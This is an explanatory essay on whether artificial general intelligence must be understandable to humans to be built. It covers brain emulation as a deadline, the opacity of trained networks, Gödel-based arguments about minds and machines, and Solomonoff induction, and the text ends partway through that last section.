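# Whether Artificial General Intelligence Must Be Understandable to Humans to Be Built

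## What would it mean for a design to be too hard for humans to understand?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and carry out the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. It is unclear whether people must understand AGI to build it. One argument holds that they must, because if a design is too hard to understand before engineers learn to copy a human brain onto a computer, the copied brain will be the first AGI. On this view, anyone designing AGI may as well assume that an understandable design exists. Judging this argument takes care because "understand", "design" and "humans" each have more than one meaning, and a design can be very hard to understand in one sense and easy in another.

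### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2026 paper, independently coined the term in 2001, and it became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Definitions have multiplied since, and *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares those used by companies. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", Google DeepMind as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft as AI that matches people at all tasks.

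"Human-level" could refer to the best person at each task, an average person or somebody picked at random. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that the term has no fixed reference point. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) simply picks a well-educated adult and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. On its scale, where 100% means AGI, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025.

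When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. Musser explained that month in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that some of the confusion about AGI comes from mixing up how general a system is with how clever it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

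Most of these definitions specify what a system can do and leave open how it does it, which matters more for the question of understanding than their disagreement over thresholds. Burnell and colleagues explicitly make this choice in their list of ten mental faculties. A machine that passed every test could be elegantly designed or a mess, and its builders might understand all of it or next to nothing. So the meaning of "AGI" does not require that anyone understand the system. Any such requirement would have to come from what it takes to build one.

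### Three routes

People might work out a design from theory by asking what learning, planning and reasoning require, then engineer a system that does those things. Of the possible routes, this is the closest to how today's leading AI systems are built, with the large complication that people write only a training procedure, which produces the rest of the system.

They might also build brain-inspired AGI, which reuses principles that the brain relies on without copying any one brain. The blog post *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* illustrates the difference with the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of thirty-odd nerve cells in crustaceans. After decades of work, neuroscientists still cannot fully explain how the cluster produces its steady rhythm, but a programmer can produce a steady rhythm with a line of code. The builder needs to know what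 a piece of the brain accomplishes and why that is useful, but can ignore the biological wiring. Both routes lead to designed AGI, meaning AGI that people engineer.

The basic idea of whole-brain emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe it in *Whole Brain Emulation*, is to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Copying only the outward behaviour would not qualify. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none, because it reproduces the processes inside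 the brain.

### Principles, procedures and finished systems

"Understanding AGI" can mean understanding the general principles of intelligence, the procedure that produces a particular system, or the finished system. Chess is a good example of how people can understand one of these without understanding the others.

Suppose a programmer writes a chess program by hand. She codes the rules, a routine that tries moves and replies several turns deep, and a formula that scores the resulting positions: nine points for a queen, one for a pawn, a deduction for an exposed king. If the program gives away a bishop, she can find out why by tracing the line of play behind the move and the score at the end of it. This may take her an afternoon, but she can explain the mistake in terms she wrote into the program herself.

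Now suppose that she trains a neural network instead. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes what the researchers and the learning algorithm each do in such a project. The researchers choose the architecture, which covers the number of artificial neurons, their arrangement and the function that each one applies. This choice defines a family of possible networks that differ only in their weights, the numbers attached to the connections. The learning algorithm then searches the family for the network whose predictions are closest, on average, to the right answers in the training data. If the result disappoints, the researchers change their settings and run the search again, but they never choose the weights themselves.

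A programmer can print out every number in a game-playing neural network and still be unable to explain why it made a particular move. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe this problem for the board game Go. The code that builds and trains a strong Go network fills a few computer screens, and students learn it in ordinary courses. Anyone with the trained network can inspect all of it, yet the two researchers knew of nobody who felt they grasped how it chose one move over another. The same is true of how language models play chess, according to the question-and-answer page *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, although researchers have worked out some small pieces of such systems. For example, they traced one model's mistaken claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 to its treating the numbers as dates.

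The hand-coder understands her finished system, while the trainer understands only her procedure. Neither needs a theory of intelligence, and a scoring formula for chess contributes very little to one. People can also understand principles of intelligence without having a system that works. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, mention learning algorithms that, given unlimited data and infinite computing power, predict any source of data at least as well as any other computable method. These algorithms fit into 100 lines of Python, and anyone who knows the mathematics can follow them, but nobody can run them as written because they need infinite computing power. It is also possible to understand a finished system without knowing how it was found. Lillicrap and Kording note that three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, and a child who has memorised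 them understands the finished player completely without knowing how anyone came up with them.

A design is comprehensible if a team of people can understand its working parts and why they work together. The design of a hand-written chess program is clearly the program itself. For a trained chess program, "the design" could mean the training code, which is comprehensible, or the network that training produces, which is not, or at least not yet. So two people can agree on every fact about a neural network and still disagree about whether humans understand its design.

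### Never, or not in time

A design is incomprehensible in principle if people could not understand it no matter how much time and help they had or what notation they used. It is incomprehensible in practice if people could understand it eventually but will not before some deadline.

The two claims need different support. Someone who says "never" needs something like a proof, or at least a reason why no future method could help. Past failure is weak evidence here. *Is intelligence understandable in principle?* answers its title with "Probably", and recalls that people before biochemistry could have asked the same about the force that animates flesh, where there turned out to be plenty to understand. Lillicrap and Kording are less sure. They say that understanding a network trained on a complex task may be impossible, or possible only for some superhuman intelligence, and suggest that researchers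 might start looking for a proof.

The claim that humans could not understand a design in time is a forecast, and it could be wrong. The post on brain-inspired AGI describes a small example, Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit of 1996. Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a chip, and the result used 37 logic gates to perform a task that looked impossible with so few parts. The circuit behaved differently on supposedly identical chips and seemed to exploit stray electrical effects. Thompson's paper did not explain the mechanism. According to the post, a good physicist with enough time and data could probably get at least a rough idea of the most important aspects, but ten times as many parts would make the job much harder. The example suggests that explaining the circuit would take more work than anyone wanted to do, and gives no reason to think the circuit is beyond human understanding.

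Any claim about whether humans can understand a design in practice therefore has to specify a deadline, a budget and who is doing the work. The deadline might be the arrival of another route to AGI, or just a competitor's launch. The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Salamon and colleagues quote, once said human-level AI would take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". He was presumably joking, but talent and money are the right sort of things to count. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even with the neighbouring fields included. With ten times as many people, a problem that was out of reach before some date may come within reach, although the problem itself is no easier.

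### Whose understanding

If "humans" means one person, large engineering projects are often too hard for humans to understand. No single engineer knows every part of an airliner. Teams cope by dividing the work so that each member can rely on the other parts without knowing how they work. A programmer who calls a sorting routine needs to know that the list will come back in order, but not how the routine sorts it.

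This only works if the design can be divided into parts that affect each other in a few known ways. If several hundred components all influence one another and no smaller description captures what they do, a thousand engineers can't understand the design much better than one can. Understanding depends on both the size of the team and the structure of the design, which is why the definition of a comprehensible design covers both the parts and the reasons they work together.

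A civilisation can also extend what it understands through better tools and notation. Salamon and colleagues count Arabic numerals among the inventions that raised the effective intelligence of human communities. Long division, for example, is much harder in Roman numerals. Similarly, nobody could describe a gas atom by atom, but nobody needs to, because temperature, pressure and a few other quantities summarise it well. Lillicrap and Kording ask whether a language of that kind might exist for neural networks. Their test is demanding: people who had the language could write a strong Go program directly, without training one. They doubt that the analogy with gases carries over to brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and shaped by a lifetime of experience.

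For designing AGI, the team is the sensible unit, with whatever tools and notation its civilisation has produced by the deadline.

### Understanding a procedure and carrying it out

A program can be understandable even if nobody could follow it step by step, as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows. The player has to move a stack of discs, largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. Only one disc can move at a time, and no disc can go on top of a smaller one. The player can move n discs by moving the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moving the largest to the target peg, and then moving the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, and since one disc takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. No method takes fewer moves, because the largest disc cannot move until all the others are on the spare peg.

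That is the whole solution, and a patient twelve-year-old can learn it. With 64 discs it takes 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 moves. At one move a second, this comes to about 585 billion years, more than forty times the age of the universe. So a person can fully understand the procedure and never be able to carry it out. They can still use that understanding to calculate where every disc will be after the ten-quintillionth move, without making any of the moves before it.

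The trained chess network, by contrast, is hard to understand even though each step in choosing a move is simple arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding. If the network has ten million weights, a clerk who took ten seconds over each multiplication would need a little over three years, without sleep, to work out one move. The clerk could do all of this correctly and still know no more about why the network chose that move. So neither the length of a computation nor the simplicity of its steps is a good guide to whether people can understand it.

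### Why it matters

Salamon and colleagues used the term "intelligibility of intelligence" for the extent to which efficient general intelligence follows from simple principles, as in physics, rather than being a collection of special-case solutions. They expected this to affect which route to general intelligence succeeds first. If intelligence is highly intelligible, they expected neuroscientists to see why the brain works, and engineers to build on that understanding, before anyone could emulate a whole brain. The less intelligible it is, the more they expected gradual progress through black-box methods and tricks copied from the brain.

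The other forecast is about safety. If intelligibility is high, people may be able to design systems transparent enough to be demonstrably safe even far above the human level. If it is low, the forecast is that AI will be too complicated for proofs or advance control. The difference between a procedure and its product matters here, because a guarantee about how a machine will behave has to hold for the finished system, and an engineer who understands the training code perfectly may still be unable to give one.

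## Why would AGI have to be understandable before brain emulation arrives?

The deadline argument compares two ways of building machine intelligence. Designers have to work out how to make something intelligent, while a team that emulates a brain may be able to copy something already intelligent without knowing why it works.

Various writers have defended or disputed parts of the argument. The numbered version below is a reconstruction, and no one named in this section necessarily endorses all of it.

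1. People can design only what they understand well enough to build.
2. Whole-brain emulation offers another route to machine intelligence, and it needs less understanding of how intelligence works.
3. If people could grasp a design only after emulation arrives, that design would not come first.

If people design AGI before anyone emulates a brain, the design will be one they could understand and build by then.

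### The logic of the deadline

Let U be the year people first understand some AGI design well enough to build it, D the year they finish building AGI, and E the year the first emulation runs. By Premise 1, D cannot come before U. If people design AGI first, D comes before E. So U ≤ D < E, which means that people understood a design before emulation arrived.

The claim that emulation needs less understanding matters because the deadline can rule out a design only if emulation might arrive before designers understand what they are building. The derivation itself does not depend on this claim. If nobody could ever emulate a brain, E would never come, and premise 1 would imply only that anyone who eventually designs AGI, perhaps in ten thousand years, will have understood the design by then. If emulating a brain took as much understanding of intelligence as designing AGI does, people would always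 have that understanding by the time they had the emulation, whichever they built first.

The conclusion is also conditional. We can know that everybody on the six o'clock train reached the station by six without knowing whether most people catch that train. Similarly, the argument gives no reason to expect that people will design AGI before brain emulation arrives, or that they will ever understand a design.

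This argument doesn't imply that intelligence is simple. A design might consist of forty thousand special-purpose parts, each the work of a different team, and a large organisation could still understand it before brain emulation arrives, as an aircraft manufacturer understands an airliner. A theory of intelligence could also be simple and still come too late. Natural selection can be explained in a paragraph, yet Darwin and Wallace published it only in 1858, after people had been breeding animals for thousands of years.

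### An invented example

Suppose nobody knows how hard AGI is to understand. There is a 30% chance that people need 30 years to understand a design well enough to build it, a 30% chance they need 100 years, and a 40% chance they never manage it. The first emulation runs in year 60. For simplicity, assume people build a design as soon as they understand it.

If premise 1 is true, people design AGI first only in the case where understanding takes 30 years, which has a probability of 0.30. In the other two cases, emulation comes first. So if people design AGI first, the probability that they understood it is 0.30/0.30, or 100%.

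In year 0, the chance that anyone will understand a design in time is still only 30%. Only someone who learns that the designers won can raise that estimate to 100%.

Now suppose people sometimes build AGI without understanding it, for example by training enormous networks or running simulated evolution and keeping whatever performs best. Suppose also that this blind search produces AGI before year 60 in half of the cases where understanding would have come too late or not at all.

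| Time needed to understand a design | Probability | Designed AGI comes first, if premise 1 holds | Designed AGI comes first, with blind search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 years | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Designers now win more than twice as often, but they understand the design in only 0.30/0.65, or about 46%, of their wins, down from 100%.

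The same calculation works for other numbers. If p is the chance that understanding comes in time, and q is the chance that blind search succeeds in time when understanding does not, the share is p / (p + (1 − p)q). With p at 0.3, even a 10% chance that blind search succeeds lowers the share to 81%. Once q passes about 43%, it is more likely than not that the builders did not understand what they built. If blind search always succeeds, the share is 30%, the same as the starting probability, so the arrival of designed AGI is no evidence that people could understand it.

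The date of emulation affects how demanding the conclusion is, but whether to believe it still depends on premise 1. If emulation arrives in year 120 and premise 1 holds, designers build AGI first in 60% of cases and always understand the design, though it may have taken them a century. If emulation arrives in year 20, designers never build AGI first, so the conclusion applies to no cases.

Estimates of when brain emulation will actually arrive are rough. According to the question-and-answer page *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, Anders Sandberg's median estimate for when it will first be available is 2064, while the economist Robin Hanson guesses that it will arrive within a century. Counting from 2026, year 60 would be 2086, which is later than Sandberg's median but within Hanson's century.

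The example also treats emulation and design as separate efforts, which they probably aren't. The same page suggests that modelling the brain's components would give designers useful insights sooner than it would produce an exact copy. The post *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* uses this to argue against working on emulation, because any partial understanding of the brain powerful enough to be useful would probably reach AI developers, who would use it to build AGI sooner. If such insights brought the 100-year design forward to year 55, p would double to 0.6 and, with q still at one half, the share would be 0.60/0.80, or 75%. On these numbers, work towards emulation makes it more likely that designers finish first and that they understand what they have built.

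### What counts as understanding enough to build

The argument therefore depends on premise 1, which is ambiguous. It could refer to the training procedure or to the trained system. If understanding the procedure is enough, premise 1 is close to a truism, because somebody has to write the code. But the conclusion then means only that people will have understood the training code, and every success of blind search counts as an understood design.

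If premise 1 means that people must understand the finished system, the conclusion is significant but the premise is doubtful, because companies already sell language models whose workings nobody can fully explain. It would be a mistake to defend premise 1 in the weak sense, where it is nearly obvious, and then draw the conclusion in the strong sense.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), wants understanding for a different reason. Kosoy's research programme aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an update that mostly stands by a 2018 essay, argues that any aspect of intelligent agency that people do not understand is a problem for the AI they design. If the AI lacks that aspect, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from badly aligned AI. If it has the aspect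 and nobody knows why or how, it is probably badly aligned itself, because good alignment is a small target and large unexplained effects tend to make designers miss it.

That second possibility makes sense only if people can build what they do not understand. So Kosoy's argument does not support premise 1 and, if anything, depends on the opposite. Kosoy does share the worry about time, and is fairly optimistic that the programme leads to a solution but much less sure that the solution will arrive soon enough, since most of the work remains to be done. The danger for Kosoy is that somebody else builds a badly aligned AI first, which could happen long before anyone copies a brain.

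*Computation complexity of AGI design*, another online essay, makes nearly the reverse of the deadline argument. It treats the search for AGI as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find a program that scores high on intelligence among all possible programs. It conjectures that the work required grows exponentially with the length of the program, so creating AGI from scratch may be out of reach for any process with limited computing power. Evolution is an obvious counterexample, because it had limited resources and produced people. The essay attributes this to luck, arguing that in an infinite universe even an absurdly improbable event happens somewhere, and only in those places is there anyone to wonder about it.

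On this view, the brain has a hard part, which evolution found by chance, and an easier part, which natural selection then tuned. People could not find a better hard part, but they could use the existing one. They would reverse engineer the brain, then either improve the easier part in place or emulate the hard part and write a new version of the easier part.

If the conjecture is right, blind search hardly ever succeeds, so q is close to zero and premise 1 is safe again. But the designers would hardly ever finish first either, so the conclusion would be nearly certain, though it would cover a case that almost never happens. Emulating only the hard part causes a further problem. A machine with a copied core and newly written surroundings would be partly designed, and it might be ready before anyone could emulate a complete brain. Its builders would need to know how to connect things to the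 core, but not how the core works.

The author calls one of the arguments for the conjecture rather vague, and agrees with a commenter that designing AGI could be exponentially hard in general but still feasible at the human level. The same commenter objected that similar reasoning would seem to rule out chess programs and object recognition, both of which exist. The author replied that those systems are narrow, whereas the argument concerns general problem-solvers. That reply is weaker now that ordinary training has produced language models that can write contracts, debug programs and explain jokes.

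### Six forecasts from 2010

Salamon and colleagues asked what to expect if intelligence is highly intelligible and if it is not. They made six forecasts for the intelligible case.

Two of the claims are about how human-level AI would arrive. The first is that it would come from a conceptual breakthrough rather than from more hardware or a slow accumulation of special-case tricks. The second is that it would therefore come with little warning. This is plausible enough, since an insight may go from missing to complete in a few months, whereas outsiders can watch a collection of ten thousand tricks grow.

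AIs smarter than people would have a large advantage in designing still more powerful algorithms, so intelligence might grow rather suddenly once it passed the human level. The paper compares the unintelligible case to a phone book, an image it applies to evolution. No simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book will generate the thousands of numbers in the second half. If intelligence were like that, even a very clever machine would have to collect the entries, and its cleverness would help less.

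The other two forecasts are that people might manage to design demonstrably safe systems and that, if progress comes through neuroscience, brain-inspired AGI would arrive before emulation. The argument in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* also suggests that AGI would come first, even if the brain is messy, since builders can ignore its wiring.

For the less intelligible case, they instead forecast gradual progress, black boxes and no control in advance. They expected developers to borrow tricks from the brain because repeating evolution's search for a brain design would take too much computing.

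In their forecast about neuroscience, Salamon and colleagues reason that if intelligence is intelligible, we should expect brain-inspired AGI before emulation. The deadline argument goes in the opposite direction, from the order of arrival to understanding. That requires ruling out the other ways in which designed AGI could come first, which Salamon and colleagues do not do. Their unintelligible case includes black boxes and borrowed tricks, which could reach the human level before emulation does. Somebody who accepts all their forecasts should therefore treat the early arrival of designed AGI as some evidence that people understood it. How much evidence depends on how often black boxes would have reached the human level before emulation anyway, which is q in the invented example.

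They leaned weakly towards intelligibility but called the evidence extremely preliminary. Part of it was that complex learning evolved separately in animals as different as octopuses, crows, elephants and primates, which suggests that it is not so hard to produce. In hindsight, the forecasts are weak because they pair simple principles of intelligence with transparent systems, and a collection of tricks with opaque ones. Modern AI mixes the two, because a short and fairly general training procedure produces networks that are very hard to interpret. The condition attached to the forecast about the brain also matters, since most recent progress in AI has come from engineering rather than neuroscience.

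### What emulation would change

Many inventions could affect AI research, but emulation is the deadline partly because a working emulation of a capable person would itself count as AGI, so no design completed later could be the first. The larger reason is that emulation would change who designs AGI.

An emulated researcher is a program, so anyone with enough hardware can copy it, run the copies side by side, and speed each one up with faster machines. A hundred emulated scientists, with a thousand copies of each running at ten times normal speed, would do a million researcher-years of work in one calendar year. Estimates of how long people need to understand something assume a supply of ordinary people who sleep, retire and take twenty-odd years to train, and that assumption fails after emulation.

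In the invented example, the design that takes 100 years has 40 years of work left when emulation arrives in year 60. If a team of emulated researchers works ten times as fast as the original team and has no other advantage, it finishes four years later, in year 64. Human minds would still have understood the design, so it was always comprehensible in principle, though not in practice until emulation arrived. The deadline is the point when ordinary humans stop being the only ones designing AGI.

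The shift to brain emulation may be gradual. Researchers may have a good enough scan before they have the computing power to run an emulation, and early emulations could be slow and expensive. An emulation that runs at a tenth of normal speed would need 400 years to do 40 years of work. A thousand copies could test a thousand ideas at once, but they could not speed up a chain of discoveries in which each depends on the last, and copies of one person are likely to share that person's blind spots. Ordinary researchers might therefore still do most of the work for some years after the first emulation.

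People have also asked whether it would be better for emulation to come first. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares the safety of three pathways: AGI built from the ground up, AGI loosely based on the brain, and emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation as a Building Block for AGI*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reports an argument by Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon that humanity might have better odds with AGI if emulation came before it. Someone can prefer that order while thinking that designed AGI will almost certainly arrive first.

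Faster researchers would not help in the remaining 40% of the invented example, where people never understand any design, because a million copies of a human mind working for a million years would still be human minds. Engineers might alter the copies, perhaps by enlarging their working memory, but the minds that then understood the design would no longer be human in the ordinary sense. Forecasts about emulation cannot settle whether any general intelligence really is beyond human understanding in this way, though a theorem might.

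## Is there any proof that humans could never understand a general intelligence?

Nobody has proved it. A proof would have to cover every possible design, because even if humans could never understand one AGI, they might be able to understand another. Similarly, people can still write a chess program by hand even though chess networks are opaque. The arguments that come closest began as attempts to prove that minds are not machines, that consciousness will always be a mystery, that AGI is impossible, or that a powerful predictor cannot be simple.

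### A mind that cannot tell which machine it is

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so precise that a machine can check every proof. If a formal system is consistent and covers basic arithmetic, it cannot prove every true statement about numbers, and it cannot prove its own consistency. Every formal system corresponds to a computer program that prints its theorems one by one, so Gödel's theorems limit such programs too.

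The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorems show people surpass machines. He said that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a statement the machine can't prove but a person can see is true. Benacerraf objected in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted in 2003) that a person can see this only by knowing that the machine is consistent, which Gödel's theorems don't establish. He then reworked the argument to find out what does follow.

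Suppose that a mathematician called Ada can prove only true things, and that there is a machine whose program she can read. Suppose also that:

- she can prove that the machine's theorems include basic arithmetic;
- she can prove that every theorem of the machine is something she could prove too;
- the machine can prove everything she can.

Ada reasons that her theorems are all true, so they cannot contradict each other. The machine's theorems are among hers, so the machine is consistent. Because she has its program, she can write "this machine is consistent" as a statement of arithmetic, which she has now proved. The machine can prove everything she can, so it can also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. Ada can prove everything the machine can, so she is inconsistent too. But she can prove only true things, so at least one of the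 three assumptions must be false.

Lucas rejected the third and concluded that people can prove more than any machine. Benacerraf pointed out that rejecting either of the others works just as well. Ada may be a machine, as long as she cannot establish which one. She could even read a printout of her own program, provided that she could not prove both that it covers arithmetic and that she can prove all of its theorems. Benacerraf concluded that if he is a machine, he cannot obey Socrates' instruction to know himself.

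Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, replied that his argument was a method for refuting any particular machine an opponent proposed, so the opponent had to propose one first. Benacerraf's paper had already discussed a similar contest, noting that there may be a low limit on the machines a human opponent can develop, so Lucas could refute every machine proposed without showing that he could refute all machines. This is close to the idea that some designs are beyond people, but Benacerraf mentioned it only as a possibility.

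Gödel was more careful than Lucas. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, reports that Gödel told the logician Hao Wang in 1972 that existing proofs had not ruled out a theorem-proving machine equal to human mathematical intuition. People might even discover such a machine by experience, but they could not prove that it was equal, or even that all its theorems about whole numbers were correct. Emil Post, another founder of modern logic, had written in 1941 that a person cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking that person can do. On Gödel's account this is too strong, because someone might construct the machine without being able to prove they had done so.

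These results limit what people can prove about a mind as capable as their own, but they don't prevent people from building one. People can also understand a design without this kind of proof. For example, the axioms of standard set theory fit on one page, and mathematicians understand them and why each one is included. But if the theory is consistent, nobody can prove that it is without making stronger assumptions.

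Koellner (2018) explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that the debate concerns only the mathematical output of an idealised mind, not abilities such as creativity or falling in love. Gödel thought he had established that either no machine can match this idealised mind or some mathematical truths are beyond human proof. Koellner shows that this either-or claim follows rigorously from natural assumptions about truth and provability, but that the same assumptions cannot establish that no machine can match the mind. Even if some facts about numbers are beyond human proof, there is no particular reason to think that the design of an AGI is beyond human understanding.

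### Known rules that produce an unknown algorithm

The physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument and, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), applied it to learning machines. A robot could learn mathematics until it was as good at it as people are. Its makers would know the learning rules because they wrote them, but the robot's final algorithm may be far too complicated for anyone to know. Perhaps human mathematical ability is an unknowable algorithm of this kind, produced by evolution and schooling.

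Penrose thinks this escape fails. The learning rules are a computation, and he argues that an adequate simulation of the robot's teachers and surroundings would be one too. Together they form a single program that outputs everything the robot will ever assert with full confidence. So anyone who knows the rules can write down a statement that, by Gödel's theorem, the robot cannot establish, however complicated its internal workings are. The robot could write it down too, and Penrose derives a contradiction from the robot's belief that its own mathematics is sound.

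But having the program is not enough for the argument. Ada also needed a proof that the machine's theorems were all ones she could prove herself, and so true. Knowing how the machine learned does not provide that proof. A teacher may know the whole syllabus and every exercise a pupil has done and still be unable to prove that the pupil will never make a mistake. So the makers could understand every line of the training procedure, end up with a mathematician as good as themselves, and be unable to prove that it is reliable.

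Penrose's book also contains a subtler argument, which logicians have tried to make precise. Koellner's sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), finds that the argument needs a concept of truth that applies to sentences about truth, and such concepts easily lead to paradoxes like "this sentence is false". According to *Penrose New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. Penrose himself concludes that consciousness must arise from quantum processes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* recounts.

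### Questions that human minds cannot answer

Monkeys cannot grasp what an electron is, however much they are taught. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that people face a similar limit with consciousness. He called this limit "cognitive closure", meaning that the ways a mind forms concepts could never lead it to grasp a particular thing. McGinn accepts that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but he argues that people cannot discover it through introspection, which shows them only their experiences, or by observing the brain, which shows them only cells and signals. In his view, the property may be ordinary, and a differently built mind might find it easy to understand.

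McGinn's argument depends on two routes of access that cannot be connected. Intelligence is different, because a person can watch what a system does, look inside it, and test whether its inner workings explain its behavior. Researchers can study why a program solved a puzzle without knowing whether it felt anything. McGinn's conclusion would bear on AGI only if general intelligence required consciousness and building consciousness required a theory of it. The usual definitions of AGI are based only on what a system can do. The comparison with monkeys is still worth taking seriously, since human brains evolved too and nothing guarantees that they can grasp everything.

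The physicist David Deutsch argues that humans could understand any general intelligence. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. An ordinary computer with enough memory and time can carry out any computation that another computer can. Deutsch thinks explanation works in a similar way, so any superior mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with tools. In his view, claiming that part of nature is beyond all explanation amounts to believing in the supernatural.

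Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from computing something to understanding it. The clerk who worked out the chess network's move by hand did not understand it. Deutsch could answer that understanding is itself a computation, so a person could in principle run whatever program amounts to understanding the network. But someone who works through a cleverer mind's reasoning with pencil and paper may understand it no better than the clerk did, and a mind enlarged enough to follow it might no longer be human. So Deutsch has not proved that humans could understand every AGI design, nor has McGinn proved that they couldn't.

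### Whether mathematics can model a mind

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith claim to have a mathematical reason why AGI will never exist, which they restated in October 2026. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they write that minds are complex systems, with many parts that keep changing how they affect one another and never settle into a stable pattern. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that people cannot obtain adequate models of such systems.

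Much of the argument depends on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each coin toss multiplies a gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the group's average after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while a gambler with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents.

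Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machine learning relies on future cases coming from the same distribution as the training data. People and their surroundings are not ergodic, so the future keeps departing from the past, and good results in training don't guarantee good results later. But no learner has such a guarantee when the world changes, including human learners. The gambling example also weakens the argument a little, because the process is not ergodic, yet one line of arithmetic describes it completely. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple case does not generalise. That may be so, but their argument then depends on their claim that complex systems have no adequate models, which the mathematics of ergodicity does not prove.

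Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, had made essentially this objection to Landgrebe and Smith's earlier book. Landgrebe and Smith compared their result to Alan Turing's theorem that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing proved that such a program would lead to a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no similar proof. Rapaport distinguishes two meanings of "cannot": that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, and that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second on evidence for the first, including eminent physicists' opinions that mathematics will not undergo the necessary revolution. Rapaport notes that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet people later invented it.

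Rapaport also denies that anyone needs a perfect model. Human drivers and speakers manage with incomplete knowledge, and an AGI only has to fall within the range of human ability. Rapaport compares the opposing argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith concede that their view allows for simulating a brain in principle, but say that the necessary models cannot be obtained in practice. An exact simulation would require the starting state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles. They add that even this would only reproduce one brain's path through life, and would not forecast an open environment. But a machine that reproduced one person's path would already have that person's intelligence, and people do not forecast open environments very well either. Landgrebe and Smith also write that the brain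 responds suitably to unprecedented situations without any preparation. If so, a physical system can cope with such situations without anyone having a mathematical model of it, and it is hard to see why a machine could do so only if someone had a model of the machine.

### An ideal predictor that nobody can run

Prediction is the part of intelligence with the best-developed theory. Ray Solomonoff published Solomonoff induction in 1964. It is a method for predicting the next symbol of any sequence that a computer program could have produced. As *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains, the method gives more weight to simpler hypotheses and updates the weights as data arrive.

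The usual version treats every program as a hypothesis. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 1/2ᴸ, and with a suitable way of writing programs the weights add up to no more than 1. After each symbol, the method discards every program that would have produced a different one. It then adds up the weights of the remaining programs that predict each possible next symbol, and guesses the symbol with the larger total.

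Suppose the shortest program for the actual sequence is K bits long. Whenever the method guesses wrong, at least half the surviving weight was on programs that predicted the wrong symbol or had nothing more to print. Those programs are eliminated, so each mistake at least halves the total weight. But the correct program always survives, so the total never drops below 1/2ᴷ, and the method makes at most K mistakes however long the sequence runs. If a 1,000-bit program produced the sequence, the method will make at most 1,000 wrong guesses.

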